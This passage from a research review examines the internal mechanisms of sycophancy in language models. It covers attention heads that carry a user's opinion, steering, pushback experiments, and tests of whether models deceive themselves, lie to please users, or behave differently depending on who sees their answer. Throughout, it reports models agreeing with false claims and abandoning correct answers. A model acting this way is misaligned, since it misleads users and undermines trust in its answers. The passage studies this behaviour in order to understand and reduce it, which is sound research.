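After the training, removing the direction for false statements reduced "sycophancy" by 22% in Mistral-7B and 42% in Gemma-2-2B. This seems to point towards truth as guide, but the trained Mistral agreed with only 2% of false claims, and a 22% reduction in that rate would be fewer than one answer in 200. The figure more likely measures how differently the model responds to right and wrong users. If so, a reduction would mean the model had become worse at telling them apart, which is compatible with truth as competitor.

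Ying and colleagues found that chat training moved sycophancy further from other kinds of falsehood. This could be compatible with Pandey's results, because Ying and colleagues compared models before and after chat training, while the Llama comparison and the preference experiments start with models that already had it. Chat training could separate sycophancy from other falsehoods, and later adjustments could leave that separation largely unchanged.

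## Evidence that a stated opinion changes which answer is retrieved

Researchers who compare a sycophantic model's processing of the same question with and without a user's opinion have found signs that the opinion steers the model towards the wrong answer before it has settled on any answer. That would fit the pattern of truth not retrieved. Under the override hypothesis, by contrast, the model first works out the correct answer and later processing outweighs it.

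### Preferences layer by layer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven open models questions from all 57 subjects of MMLU. Before each question they added a remark such as "I believe the right answer is B", naming a wrong option chosen at random. The models gave the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across models. These rates overstate how often the remark overrode what a model knew, because they include questions the models would have got wrong anyway, and a model guessing at random would match the user 25% of the time.

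To find out when the preference for the user's answer appears, the researchers applied the logit lens after each layer and gave every option a decision score:

DS(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min).

Here l_x is the option's logit, and l_min and l_max are the lowest and highest logits among the four options. The leading option scores 1 and the last scores 0. If the logits for Venus, Mercury, Earth and Mars are 6, 4, 0 and 0, then Mercury scores 4/6, or 0.67.

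In Llama-3.1-8B, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer was strongly ahead in the first ten layers, with or without the remark. At around layers 16 to 19, the correct answer pulled ahead when the remark was absent, and the user's answer pulled ahead when it was present. Wang and colleagues observe that under pressure the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer".

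This observation doesn't fit well with the word "overridden" in the paper's title. If the correct answer was never ahead, the user's opinion prevented the model from forming a preference for it, rather than overturning one. That is overriding only in the loose sense that the model would have used its knowledge if the user had not stated an opinion.

The decision score is rough, though, because it ignores the size of a lead. An option that is barely ahead in an early layer still scores 1. The averages may also include questions that Llama couldn't answer, as the agreement rates do, and on those questions no preference for the truth would have formed anyway.

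The researchers also swapped activations between runs with and without the stated opinion, at the layer where the two runs' predictions differed most. In Llama, this was layer 32. Inserting the activation from the run without the opinion into the run with it cut sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap raised sycophancy to 47% on plain questions. But Llama-3.1-8B has only 32 layers, so this comes close to swapping the outputs themselves. The result confirms that the two runs differ at the end but doesn't show where the difference arose.

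### Three versions of one question

Chen and colleagues located the difference more precisely by adding a third version of each question, the letter swap from their screening. Applied to the planet example, their design looks like this:

| Run | User's remark | Options | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | (A) Venus, (B) Mercury, (C) Earth, (D) Mars | B |
| Opinion | "I believe the answer is (A)" | (A) Venus, (B) Mercury, (C) Earth, (D) Mars | A |
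| Label-swapped | None | (B) Venus, (A) Mercury, (C) Earth, (D) Mars | A |

The answer changes from B to A in both altered runs, but it is wrong only in the opinion run, because A is the correct letter in the label-swapped run. A part of the model that helps change the answer in both runs is probably involved in choosing letters generally, while a part that matters only in the opinion run is probably related to the user's remark.

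The researchers took the residual stream at the answer position in the plain run, inserted it at the same layer of an altered run, and measured how far the answer moved back towards B. Let Δ be the logit of the plain run's answer minus the logit of the altered run's answer. The normalized logit difference is

(Δ_patched − Δ_altered) / (Δ_plain − Δ_altered).

Suppose B's logit is 4 higher than A's in the plain run, 2 lower in the opinion run, and 1 higher after a patch. The measure is then (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 0.5, so the patch has undone half of the shift. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the original gap. The model can change its answer well before the measure reaches 1. Here, A and B are equally likely at 2/6, or about 0.33, and at 0.5 the model is about 2.7 times as likely to say B as A.

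In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the label-swapped run had almost no effect up to layer 16, but the effect jumped at layer 17. The logit lens results were consistent with this, since the correct letter had a probability of 0.23 at layer 16 in the plain run, which is about chance. Chen and colleagues call the step that begins at layer 17 answer retrieval. It begins at layer 18 in Mistral-7B and layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B.

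Patching the opinion run began to have an effect earlier, at around layer 12. By then, something in the activations at the answer position was already pushing the model towards the user's answer, although the logit lens didn't yet show any answer there. The researchers call this step opinion registration.

### The heads that carry the opinion

The same patching procedure was also applied to one attention head at a time. From layer 17 onwards, mostly the same heads had large effects in the opinion run and the label-swapped run, and the effects in the two runs had a correlation of 0.85. Before layer 17, the correlation was only 0.26, and some heads had a large effect only in the opinion run.

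Chen and colleagues then trained probes on what each head writes at the answer position. In the opinion run, the outputs of the early heads strongly encoded the user's answer but not the correct one. The late heads' outputs encoded whichever answer the model was about to give, which was the correct one in the plain run and the user's in the opinion run.

Disabling the early heads restored correct answers. After screening, every answer in the opinion run was sycophantic. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the four most influential early heads with those from the plain run, the sycophancy rate fell to 13.5%. Setting a single head to zero raised accuracy in the opinion run by as much as 44 percentage points, and lowered accuracy on plain questions by at most 6 points. In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion's influence was spread over more heads.

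These heads do more than copy a letter. Eight of Llama's ten strongest early heads were the same when the questions had no lettered options, when the user gave the opinion after the model had already answered correctly, and when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, such as by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element".

The early heads may not carry the answer itself. The researchers took pairs of unrelated quiz questions, each with its own false opinion, and moved a head's output from one question to the other. If the output contained an answer such as "Venus", that answer should have become more likely in the new setting. This happened with the late heads, but the effect was only about a fifth as large with the early heads. The early heads therefore probably carry something closer to a pointer, meaning something like "the option this user named",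 which a later step has to look up.

### Redirected attention

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, examined how that look-up goes wrong. They used 489 quiz questions with four options, and had the user give a short argument for a wrong option that appealed to logic, credibility or emotion. The opening instructions told the model not to let the user's arguments or confidence determine its answer. On questions the models could answer, they still switched to the option the user argued for between 30% and 55% of the time.

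The researchers paired each persuasive prompt with a neutral one. They then ran the persuasive prompt, replacing one attention head's output at a time with its output from the neutral prompt. In Llama-3-8B, doing this for head 24 in layer 17 raised the probability of the correct answer by 47.3 percentage points. The next most effective replacement raised it by 12.0 points. Layer 17 is also where answer retrieval begins in the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B.

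A head's output depends on its attention pattern, which sets how much it draws from each earlier position, and on the content at those positions. To separate the two, Sun and colleagues restored the neutral attention pattern and left the content as it was under persuasion.

| Model | Gain from restoring the whole output | Gain from restoring attention alone | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 47.3 points | 42.1 points | 89% |
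| Gemma-3-12B | 65.7 | 56.9 | 87% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 36.4 | 27.1 | 74% |
| Qwen3-4B, head 29 | 28.4 | 19.9 | 70% |
| Qwen3-4B, head 31 | 36.1 | 28.2 | 78% |

So the argument did most of its damage by making these heads attend to the wrong option. They copy whichever option they attend to.

The researchers found a single direction in the activations of the option tokens that largely controls this attention. When they removed it from every option and added a large amount of it to one, Llama picked that option 56% of the time and the other three models between 76% and 90%, against 25% by chance. Heads in earlier layers set the strength of this direction in each option, partly based on the name of the option that the user argued for. To test this, the researchers replaced the name in the arguments, so that "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator" became "A person was a skilled navigator".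 They then gave Llama the original arguments but swapped in the outputs of eight earlier heads from the anonymous version, which raised the probability of the correct answer by 38 percentage points.

Sun and colleagues also report that when persuasion succeeds, the head's output jumps from one option to another, with little sign of gradual drift. But they kept only cases in which the model's answer led by at least 10 percentage points both before and after the argument, which would have removed many of the cases in between.

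Options compete for a head's attention much as they compete for probability. Suppose a head's score for Mercury is 3 and its score for each other option is 0. Mercury then gets 87% of the attention that goes to the options. If the user's argument raises the score for Venus to 6, Venus gets 95% and Mercury 5%, even though Mercury's own score is still 3. Whether researchers classify the truth as a competitor or as not retrieved therefore depends partly on where they look. At the option tokens, the truth appears to have been outweighed, while at the answer position, the model appears to have hardly retrieved it.

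### Whether the mechanism predates alignment training

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then turn it into an assistant through alignment training. If sycophancy came from a learned drive to please people, one might expect the mechanism behind it to appear in the second stage.

Much of this mechanism is present before alignment training. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the user's opinion with a bare false statement of the answer. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same as in the chat version. Alignment training barely changed the late heads' average effect (0.117 before and 0.118 after), but the average effect of the early heads that were strongest in the chat version more than doubled, from 0.051 to 0.116.

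Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, widened the question to four kinds of misleading cue:

- a user's suggestion of a wrong answer
- a made-up record of the model having given that answer earlier
- an irrelevant fact about a wrong option
- a worked example that gives the same question a wrong answer

In versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters, restoring the outputs that eight attention heads produced without the cue reversed between 69% and 92% of the errors, pooled over the four cues. Restoring random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. The strongest heads in Llama and OLMo-2-7B are in the same positions as those Sun and colleagues found, including head 24 in layer 17.

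The researchers then copied weights for six of these heads from the base Llama into Tulu-3-8B, an assistant built on it. These weights help determine which tokens the heads attend to and what they output. Tulu gave the cued wrong answer on 80% of the test questions before the change and on 81% to 82% afterward. Alignment training therefore did not act mainly through these weights, though it could still have changed the input the heads receive from the rest of the model.

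Comparing base and chat models can mislead, because many base models can barely answer questions in a chat format. In that format, the base Llama never switched to a stated opinion on questions it could otherwise answer correctly, while the chat version did so on 48%. In plain text, which both can handle, the base version switched on 75% and the chat version on 58%. Across six models tested in plain text, alignment training clearly reduced the rate in four and raised it in one.

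The behaviour appears in chat after very little training. Gupta and colleagues trained the base Llama on about 200 ordinary assistant replies that contained no cues. The model then gave the cued answer on 86% to 94% of the test questions, compared with 80% for a version trained on 939,000 examples. These rates are high for all the models because the test questions were ones on which Llama's chat version had already given the cued answer.

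The researchers compared checkpoints of Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 from before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The cue's effect on the probability of the wrong answer grew in 12 of 13 comparisons, mostly by less than 8 percentage points. When they swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the earlier and later checkpoints of the 7B and 8B models, the effect of a user's suggestion moved 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. This final stage rewards answers that a program can check, so the increase probably doesn't come from rewarding agreement.

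The evidence is strongest for multiple-choice questions. On open quiz questions, patching the same heads reversed only 15.6% of the errors in Gemma-2-2B and 7.1% in Llama, barely more than patching the best random set of heads. Chen and colleagues found that Llama's early heads kept nearly the same ranking on open questions, but the ranking can stay the same even if the heads as a group have less effect.

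### The fit with the deflationary account

Together, these studies describe how a model can produce a false answer without using information about which answer is true. The early heads pass on which option the user favours, and the later heads attend to that option. No step requires the model to register that Mercury is correct, even though it avoids that answer. The process resembles that of the parents who stop reading reports of the trial and listen to people who vouch for their son, which is all that Mele's account of self-deception requires.

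The results are also consistent with Bermúdez's account, since the early heads represent something like the answer that the model would be aiming for. But they represent what the user prefers, which is much less than an aim to believe it. The results don't support Davidson's account, but they don't refute it either, because having a user identify the wrong answer isn't a fair test of it.

The deflationary account does require a motive, and the evidence fits that requirement less well. A model has no obvious reason to want an irrelevant fact or a wrongly worked example to be right, yet both act through largely the same attention heads as a user's opinion. Gupta and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B even followed users who said that they knew nothing about the topic and that they were almost certainly wrong. It chose the option such a user named 71% of the time, compared with 14% when nobody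 named one. This looks more like one of Mele's "cold" biases, in which vivid information gets too much weight.

The effect may be partly social. Wang and colleagues found that "I believe" produced about 13.6% more agreement than "they believe", while a user's claimed level of expertise made a difference of at most 4.4% in any model. Chat training also strengthened the heads that carry opinions much more than the ones that retrieve answers. Mele allows a desire to work by triggering cold biases, so a cold mechanism that training has tuned to respond to users could loosely resemble what he describes, though the evidence for a motive is much weaker than the evidence for the bias.

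### Whether the truth is really absent

The claim that the model fails to retrieve the truth depends heavily on the logit lens, which missed the opinion from layers 12 to 16. It could also have missed information about the correct answer.

The label-swapped run doesn't close this gap. Suppose that by layer 14 the plain run's activations at the answer position already marked Mercury as correct, without yet specifying a letter. If they were inserted into the label-swapped run, they would still lead to Mercury, which now has the letter A. The answer would stay at A and the normalized logit difference would be 0, just as if the activations had carried no information. The near-zero values up to layer 16 therefore show that the model hasn't yet chosen a letter, but it may already have identified the planet. The probes on the early heads help a little, but they used only the ten directions along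 which each head's output varied most, and a faint truth signal could lie outside those.

The truth is almost certainly still present at other positions. Setting the early heads to zero restored correct answers without adding any information about planets, so the opinion run must already have contained what the model needed to find them. That information is most likely at the option tokens. In the base-model experiment by Chen and colleagues, the false statement came after the options. Each position in these models can draw only on earlier text, so the activations at the options were identical with and without the statement. In that experiment, "truth not retrieved" can only mean that the truth didn't reach the answer position.

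Sun and colleagues placed the user's argument before the options, where it could have changed how the model represented them. Their probes on the option tokens still distinguished the correct option from the one the user argued for, with 81% to 90% accuracy on new questions, but a probe could do this just by detecting which option the argument had promoted. Better evidence is that a small correction, trained to adjust what the heads attend to, raised OLMo-2-7B's accuracy under persuasion from 49% to 90% on new questions. Rejecting the promoted option and guessing among the other three would get only a third right, so the model must still have had information about the correct answer after processing the argument.

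Another weakness of the normalized logit difference is that it compares only two answers. In the worked example, Mercury's logit was 2 lower than Venus's in the opinion run. The logits for Venus, Mercury and Earth could have been 6, 4 and 0, or they could have been 2, 0 and 0. In the first case, Mercury is still far ahead of Earth, which nobody has mentioned, so the correct answer still has some influence, though less than Venus. Mercury's decision score would be 0.67. In the second case, Mercury is level with Earth, so the correct answer has had no influence and its score would be 0. As with probe scores, it is fairer to compare Mercury with the options that nobody has mentioned.

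### Reconciling this with the override finding

Pandey presents evidence that some heads in Gemma-2-2B suppress agreement. Much of the apparent conflict between this evidence and a mechanism in which the truth never reaches the answer position comes from what each method can detect.

Pandey's method can detect almost nothing that Chen and colleagues' method is designed to find, and vice versa. Pandey looked for heads that respond differently to users who are right and users who are wrong. Both kinds of user state an opinion, so the comparison cancels out anything that merely registers the opinion. Chen and colleagues compared the same question with and without an opinion, which cancels out anything the model computes about the truth in both runs.

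A head that detects the user's mistake and counteracts it wouldn't cancel out, because the plain run contains no mistake to detect. It would get a negative score, since removing its contribution would make the model more sycophantic. Chen and colleagues selected the heads with the highest positive scores, so they would have left it out. They do mention some heads with negative scores. When the user rejected Llama's correct first answer and proposed another, several early heads favoured the correct answer more than they had before the user objected. A head that counteracts the user's mistake would do the same, but these heads may only have been repeating the first answer, which was still in the conversation.

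The tasks also differ. Pandey's users asked "Am I correct?", which a model can hardly answer properly without comparing the claim with its stored knowledge. In a multiple-choice question, the model can follow the pointer to the user's option without making that comparison. We would therefore expect more competition in the first task and more failed retrieval in the second.

Both mechanisms can probably exist in one model, and Gemma-2-2B is the best candidate. Gupta and colleagues found seven heads in it that carry misleading suggestions. Restoring the outputs these heads produce without the suggestion reversed 80% of the errors on cases that the researchers hadn't used to choose the heads. The heads Pandey identified in the same model have the opposite effect on agreement. An opinion could therefore steer retrieval towards the user's answer while other heads detect the error and counteract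 the agreement, and the model would agree with the user when that counteracting effect was too weak.

That account can be tested on questions that Gemma answers correctly when no opinion is stated but sycophantically when one is. Researchers could keep the opinion in the prompt, remove the error signal, and measure whether the correct answer becomes less likely relative to the wrong options that the user didn't suggest. If it does, the signal was still supporting the correct answer even when the model answered sycophantically. If nothing changes, and the signal was demonstrably removed, Pandey's heads prevent some sycophantic answers but play no part in the ones that occur.

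## Evidence from pushback that names no alternative answer

Bare pushback, such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", is a fairer test of Davidson's account than a stated opinion, because it gives the model no wrong answer to follow. To give in, the model has to identify the answer to abandon and then find another.

Models also respond differently to stated opinions and to challenges. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) ranked ten commercial models by how far they changed their verdicts on 240 short moral scenarios. Different wordings of a stated opinion produced similar rankings (an average correlation of 0.82), and so did different wordings of a civil challenge (0.88). But the correlation between the opinion rankings and the challenge rankings averaged −0.01. Stated opinions moved GPT-5 mini the most, by 38 percentage points, but a mild challenge moved it by only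 5. The two kinds of ranking agreed more when the models had to answer yes or no.

### Heads that work against the correct answer

Chen and colleagues looked for the difference inside Llama-3.1-8B, using conversations in which the model first answered correctly and then switched to a wrong answer after pushback that named no alternative. They patched each attention head's output from just before the first answer into the point just before the second, to find the heads that contributed to the switch.

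Most of the heads that contributed under bare pushback were not the ones that carry a stated opinion. Among the early heads, effects under bare pushback correlated at only 0.27 with effects when the user proposed another answer, and only four heads ranked in the top ten for both. Mistral-7B also used a largely different set of heads for pushback.

Several of Llama's heads favoured the correct answer when the user proposed another one, but worked against it when the user only expressed doubt. Chen and colleagues trained probes on these heads' outputs and found that several of the heads strongly encode the correct answer after the pushback. They conclude that the heads suppress it.

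This is the closest any of the experiments comes to truth as guide. For an attention head to lower Mercury's score after the user asks "Are you sure?", its input must include some information about which planet's score to lower. If that information comes from the model's representation of the truth, then that representation is helping the model avoid the truth. The parents are in the same position if they keep putting off the one witness who saw their son hand over the documents.

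The patching result doesn't establish that a head suppressed Mercury, though. If a head added 1 to Mercury's logit before the first answer and nothing before the second, restoring its earlier output would raise the logit even though the head had never lowered it. Setting the head's output to zero in the second round would distinguish suppression from lost support, because Mercury's logit would rise only if the head had been lowering it.

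### Heads that attend to the user's disagreement

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* studies the same kind of reversal in two smaller models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream at layer 15 detected whether the model gives in, with 99.6% accuracy. Only a small group of attention heads in the middle layers carried a strong signal.

Probes this accurate may partly be detecting the wording of the reply, since a model that gives in often starts by apologising. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, used only activations from before the reply and tested their probes on new questions. The best AUROC was 0.58 in a small Qwen model and 0.55 in a small Llama model, although in a pilot the Qwen probe had scored 0.81 on its training data.

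In the study of Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, the researchers also steered the models away from giving in. Steering the selected heads lowered the share of right answers the models abandoned from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama. Steering the residual stream made almost no difference in Gemma, and in Llama it did no better than steering in a random direction.

A model that abandons fewer right answers may just have become more stubborn, in which case it should also correct fewer of its wrong ones. I calculated the correction rates from the published accuracy figures. After the challenge, Llama corrected 25% of its wrong first answers without steering and 22% with it, while Gemma corrected 24% without steering and 39% with it. Each percentage is based on only about 80 answers, but steering doesn't seem to have made either model generally stubborn.

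The study also compared the 32 Gemma heads that best predicted giving in with the 32 that predicted it worst. During the model's second reply, the best predictors attended mainly to the user's disagreement and the model's apology, while the worst spread their attention more evenly over the conversation. A head that attends to the disagreement can transmit the fact that the user objects without any information about which answer is right. The best predictors therefore seem more likely to carry the pressure signal than the truth signal.

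Another result from Gemma gives more direct evidence about the role of the truth. Steering the model along a direction that earlier research had linked to truthfulness made both its first and second answers more accurate, but it still abandoned about the same share of its right answers. Strengthening the model's representation of the truth should have raised that share if the truth was a guide and lowered it if the truth was a competitor. However, a direction that makes answers more truthful in general may not carry information about which answer is correct.

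### The model's own earlier answer

The main alternative to the intentionalist reading is that the heads may simply be lowering the score of whatever answer the user objected to. This alternative arises because Chen and colleagues kept only conversations in which the first answer was correct, so the correct answer and the answer the model just gave are always the same letter. As with the ally trials in Jayabahu's game, a probe trained to detect one also detects the other.

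Some language models contain attention heads that lower a word's score whether or not the word is true. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes one in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict that "love" will come next. The head finds the earlier "love" and lowers the word's score, which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes heads that similarly lower the score of a repeated name in models with up to a billion parameters.

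The heads that Chen and colleagues found probably aren't doing exactly copy suppression, which acts on a word the model already predicts, because these heads act before the model has settled on a letter. But a similar rule, "make the latest proposed answer less likely", would explain why they reverse their role. If the user has proposed Venus, the rule makes Venus less likely and so helps Mercury. If the user has only expressed doubt, the latest proposal is the model's own, and the rule makes Mercury less likely. To show the same reversal, a head that tracked the truth would have to help Mercury in the first conversation and work against it in the second.

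A negated question requires a model to avoid the answer to its ordinary version, which isn't in the text. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, still gave the original answer (here, Madrid) between 37% and 71% of the time on questions whose ordinary versions they had answered correctly.

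When Gemma 3 12B did avoid the original answer, some heads attended less to "Spain", which weakened the retrieval of Madrid, and other components promoted an alternative it often gave, such as Paris. If the models used their knowledge of the answer to decide what to exclude, they should have been best at avoiding the answers they were most confident in, but they repeated those answers more often. This is closer to failing to retrieve the truth than to using the truth as a guide to what to avoid.

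The comparison is only suggestive, because following an instruction is different from giving in to a user. But it does make the earlier-answer explanation more plausible. These models seem to be poor at using an unstated truth to decide which answer to avoid, and after pushback they don't have to, because that answer is already in the conversation.

### Whether models abandon right answers more readily than wrong ones

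If the truth guided the avoidance, models should abandon right answers more readily than wrong ones. When Tran told Qwen2.5-7B that its answers to 200 trivia questions seemed wrong, without suggesting others, the model replaced 71 of its 119 right answers with wrong ones and 12 of its 81 wrong answers with right ones. These counts don't show that it abandoned right answers more readily, because they leave out any wrong answers it replaced with other wrong ones. A random change will rarely produce the right answer to an open-ended question, and Tran thinks the challenge mostly added randomness.

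Four-option questions allow a fairer comparison. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged four small open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With up to 96 tokens for its reply, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. A model has to abandon a wrong answer to correct it, so Qwen3-4B abandoned wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. The same was true in nine of Lee's ten settings.

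The 43.2% also can't come from guessing. If the model had abandoned every wrong answer and picked at random from the other three options, it would have corrected only a third of them. When it had room to reason, it switched to the correct answer more often than chance would predict.

Commercial models vary more. On arithmetic questions with two possible verdicts, Huang and Zhang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 65 percentage points more likely to drop a wrong answer than a right one after a mild challenge. When the user asserted the opposite verdict, Claude Haiku 4.5 was 16.5 points more likely to drop a right answer than a wrong one. Truth as guide predicts this result, but the model may simply have been agreeing with the user.

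These comparisons share a weakness. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so pushback changes their wrong answers more easily. This could hide a tendency to avoid the truth.

Lee also tested whether the same internal signal precedes both kinds of change. Lee trained a probe only on wrong first answers, to predict which ones the model would correct, and then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. With short replies, the probe's AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model and layer. The probe improved on predictions from the model's confidence alone when replies were short, but added nothing to them when replies were full.

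Steering had a similar effect. When Qwen3-4B had no room to reason, steering that reduced how often it abandoned right answers from 6.1% to zero also reduced how often it corrected wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%. Chen and colleagues likewise had Llama give its second answer immediately. When models answer this way, much of their response to pushback may be a general readiness to change answers, whether right or wrong. This doesn't settle which answer the heads encode.

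### An experiment with wrong first answers

To find out, researchers would have to run the pushback experiment on conversations that begin with a wrong answer. Confident errors are the natural place to start, because low confidence couldn't explain why the model changes its mind. They are also common enough to test. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to about 7,200 trivia questions, and the model endorsed 68% of its wrong answers, or roughly 1,200.

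Researchers need planted errors as well as confident ones, because a model that confidently answers "Venus" presumably also takes Venus to be correct, and Davidson's account concerns what self-deceivers believe. To plant an error, researchers choose a question the model can answer correctly and write a wrong answer into the conversation as if the model had given it.

| Conversation begins with | Answer given | Answer the model favours | Correct answer |
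|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own right answer | Mercury | Mercury | Mercury |
| The model's own confident error | Venus | Venus | Mercury |
| A planted error | Earth | Mercury | Mercury |

Chen and colleagues studied only the first kind of conversation, in which the three answers coincide. The new experiment could go as follows:

1. Collect errors that the model repeats when researchers reword the question and endorses when they ask it to check. Plant errors on questions that it reliably gets right.
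2. Push back in the same words each time, and have the model answer immediately.
3. Apply the original probes, unchanged, to the same heads, and count how often they pick out the answer given and how often the correct one. Then repeat this with newly trained probes.
4. Set the heads' output to zero after the pushback, and measure what happens to each option.

If the heads encode Venus after a confident error, they aren't tracking which answer is correct. They could be tracking what the model said or what it believes, and the planted errors would distinguish the two. If the heads encode Earth after a planted error, they are tracking what the model appears to have said. The model would then be retreating from its own statements, which were true in the original experiment only because the researchers selected true ones. Mele's account could easily accommodate this result, but Davidson's would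 lose its best evidence from pushback.

If the heads instead encode Mercury after a planted error, they carry information that the conversation doesn't state. That alone wouldn't support Davidson, because the heads might be helping to correct the planted mistake. The fourth step would settle this by showing whether Mercury becomes more likely without the heads, which would mean they were using the truth to steer the model away from it, or less likely, which would mean they were promoting the truth over the mistake.

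The model's new answer would provide a further check. When it abandons Earth, it should pick Mercury, the correct answer, a third of the time if it is guessing, more often if it is drawn to the truth, and less often if it is avoiding the truth.

It would be more surprising if the heads encoded Mercury after a confident error, since the model's first answer showed no sign of that knowledge. It is still possible, because Kumaran and colleagues found that models can sometimes recognise and correct their own mistakes.

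Part of this experiment has already been done. In *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs*, Singha Roy, Jhaveri and Triantafyllopoulos (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B a long text containing the answer to a question, then asked whether it was sure of its reply, yes or no. Silencing five attention heads raised the share of correct answers it stood by from 67.5% to 82.5%. With planted wrong answers, the model said "no" every time, before and after the silencing.

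The five heads therefore don't simply push the model towards "no". They might be specific to doubting right answers, as "truth as guide" would predict. But the model already rejected every planted wrong answer, probably because its text contained the right one, so other parts of the model could perhaps have rejected them without these heads. Planted errors that the model only sometimes rejects would make a more sensitive test.

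## Separating self-deception from lying and from ordinary updating

A model that gives a sycophantic answer may be lying to please the user, or it may be updating on the user's remark without a motive, as it would on a textbook. A self-deceiver differs from a liar because it ends up believing the false answer, and from an ordinary updater because it believes the answer partly due to a motive.

Revising an answer on someone's word can be reasonable, so it matters how much the model's probabilities change. Suppose a model gives Mercury a probability of 97% and each of three other planets 1%, and that users are right 70% of the time, with their mistakes spread evenly over the three wrong options. A user then says "Venus" 70% of the time when Venus is right and 10% of the time when Mercury is. By Bayes' rule, hearing "Venus" should raise the probability of Venus from 1% to about 7% and leave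 Mercury above 90%. The model should switch to Venus only if the user is right more than 97% of the time. A model that switches for a less reliable user gives the remark too much weight, but it might give too much weight to any claim in its prompt.

The table shows what each explanation predicts if the motive in question is a desire for the user's approval.

| Test | Lying to please the user | Updating too readily | Motivated bias |
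|---|---|---|---|
| An equally reliable stranger makes the claim | Fewer false answers | No change | Fewer false answers |
| The user wants an answer to be right but doesn't claim that it is | The model agrees | No effect | The model leans towards it |
| The user can't see the reply | The correct answer returns | No change | The false answer may persist |
| Reading the model's own verdict | Mercury | Venus | Venus |

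### Who makes the claim

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) that sycophancy about facts is mostly a failure of in-context updating, the generally useful process by which models revise answers using information in the prompt. They tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They kept the questions that the models answered correctly and added a sentence to each endorsing the wrong option that another model found most plausible.

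The researchers attributed this sentence to the user, a friend, an expert, a textbook, several sources in agreement or a lookup tool. Credible sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user did. The models also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

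These results count against a motive specific to approval, since contradicting the user in favour of a professor is unlikely to win the user's approval. They don't rule out such a motive, because the models still followed the user more often than they followed a friend or other person with no credentials, and a wish to please could explain that gap. But users who report a friend's answer without endorsing it may also seem to doubt it, which would be a reason to give it less weight.

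Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a difference in the other direction. After a model answered wrongly, they gave it a note with evidence for the right answer, introduced either as "a reference note" or with "I think". Llama-3.1-8B corrected itself 60.7% of the time after the reference note and 53.9% of the time when the evidence seemed to come from the user. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 53.7% and 40.0%. A model seeking approval should have corrected itself more often when the evidence seemed to come from the user.

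### Who sees the answer

A model that lies to win the user's approval has no reason to lie once the user can't see its answer. Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both conditions, they told the models that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both.

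This could have happened because the models ignored the instructions about the audience. The researchers therefore asked the models who would receive the reply and gave them a side task in which the best choice depended on the recipient. In one version, choosing "RELAY" earned 0.8 points if the user received the reply and nothing otherwise, while "SAFE" earned 0.4 points either way. These checks confirmed that the models understood the instructions and used them when they were relevant.

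The audience result is evidence against lying to please the user, at least as a calculated strategy. A model that kept its view and chose its answers to suit the audience should have given the grader the correct answer. It also had little reason to mislead the user, since it was told in both prompts that only correctness counted.

But a model could seek approval without calculating. Shapira and colleagues note that human raters prefer replies that affirm the user, and that models trained to predict their ratings score such replies higher, so training on those ratings rewards agreement. Since users see most of a model's replies, it may never have needed to learn to agree only when a user was watching. It could have acquired a habit of agreeing regardless of who it is told will see the reply, just as people brought up never to contradict their elders might still defer to them on an anonymous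 form.

Models respond to stated audiences in some settings. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had models vote on whether a group should display an apple or a banana. They told each model that it preferred one fruit and that other people preferred the alternative. Four of the six models gave in more often when the ballot was named than when it was secret. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot, but conformed much more when the prompt said the vote would count in its performance review. These models can adjust their agreement to social consequences, so it is less likely that they agree out of a habit that ignores all audiences. However, the question had no right answer and the researchers had assigned the preferences, so the models may just have been role-playing people at a meeting.

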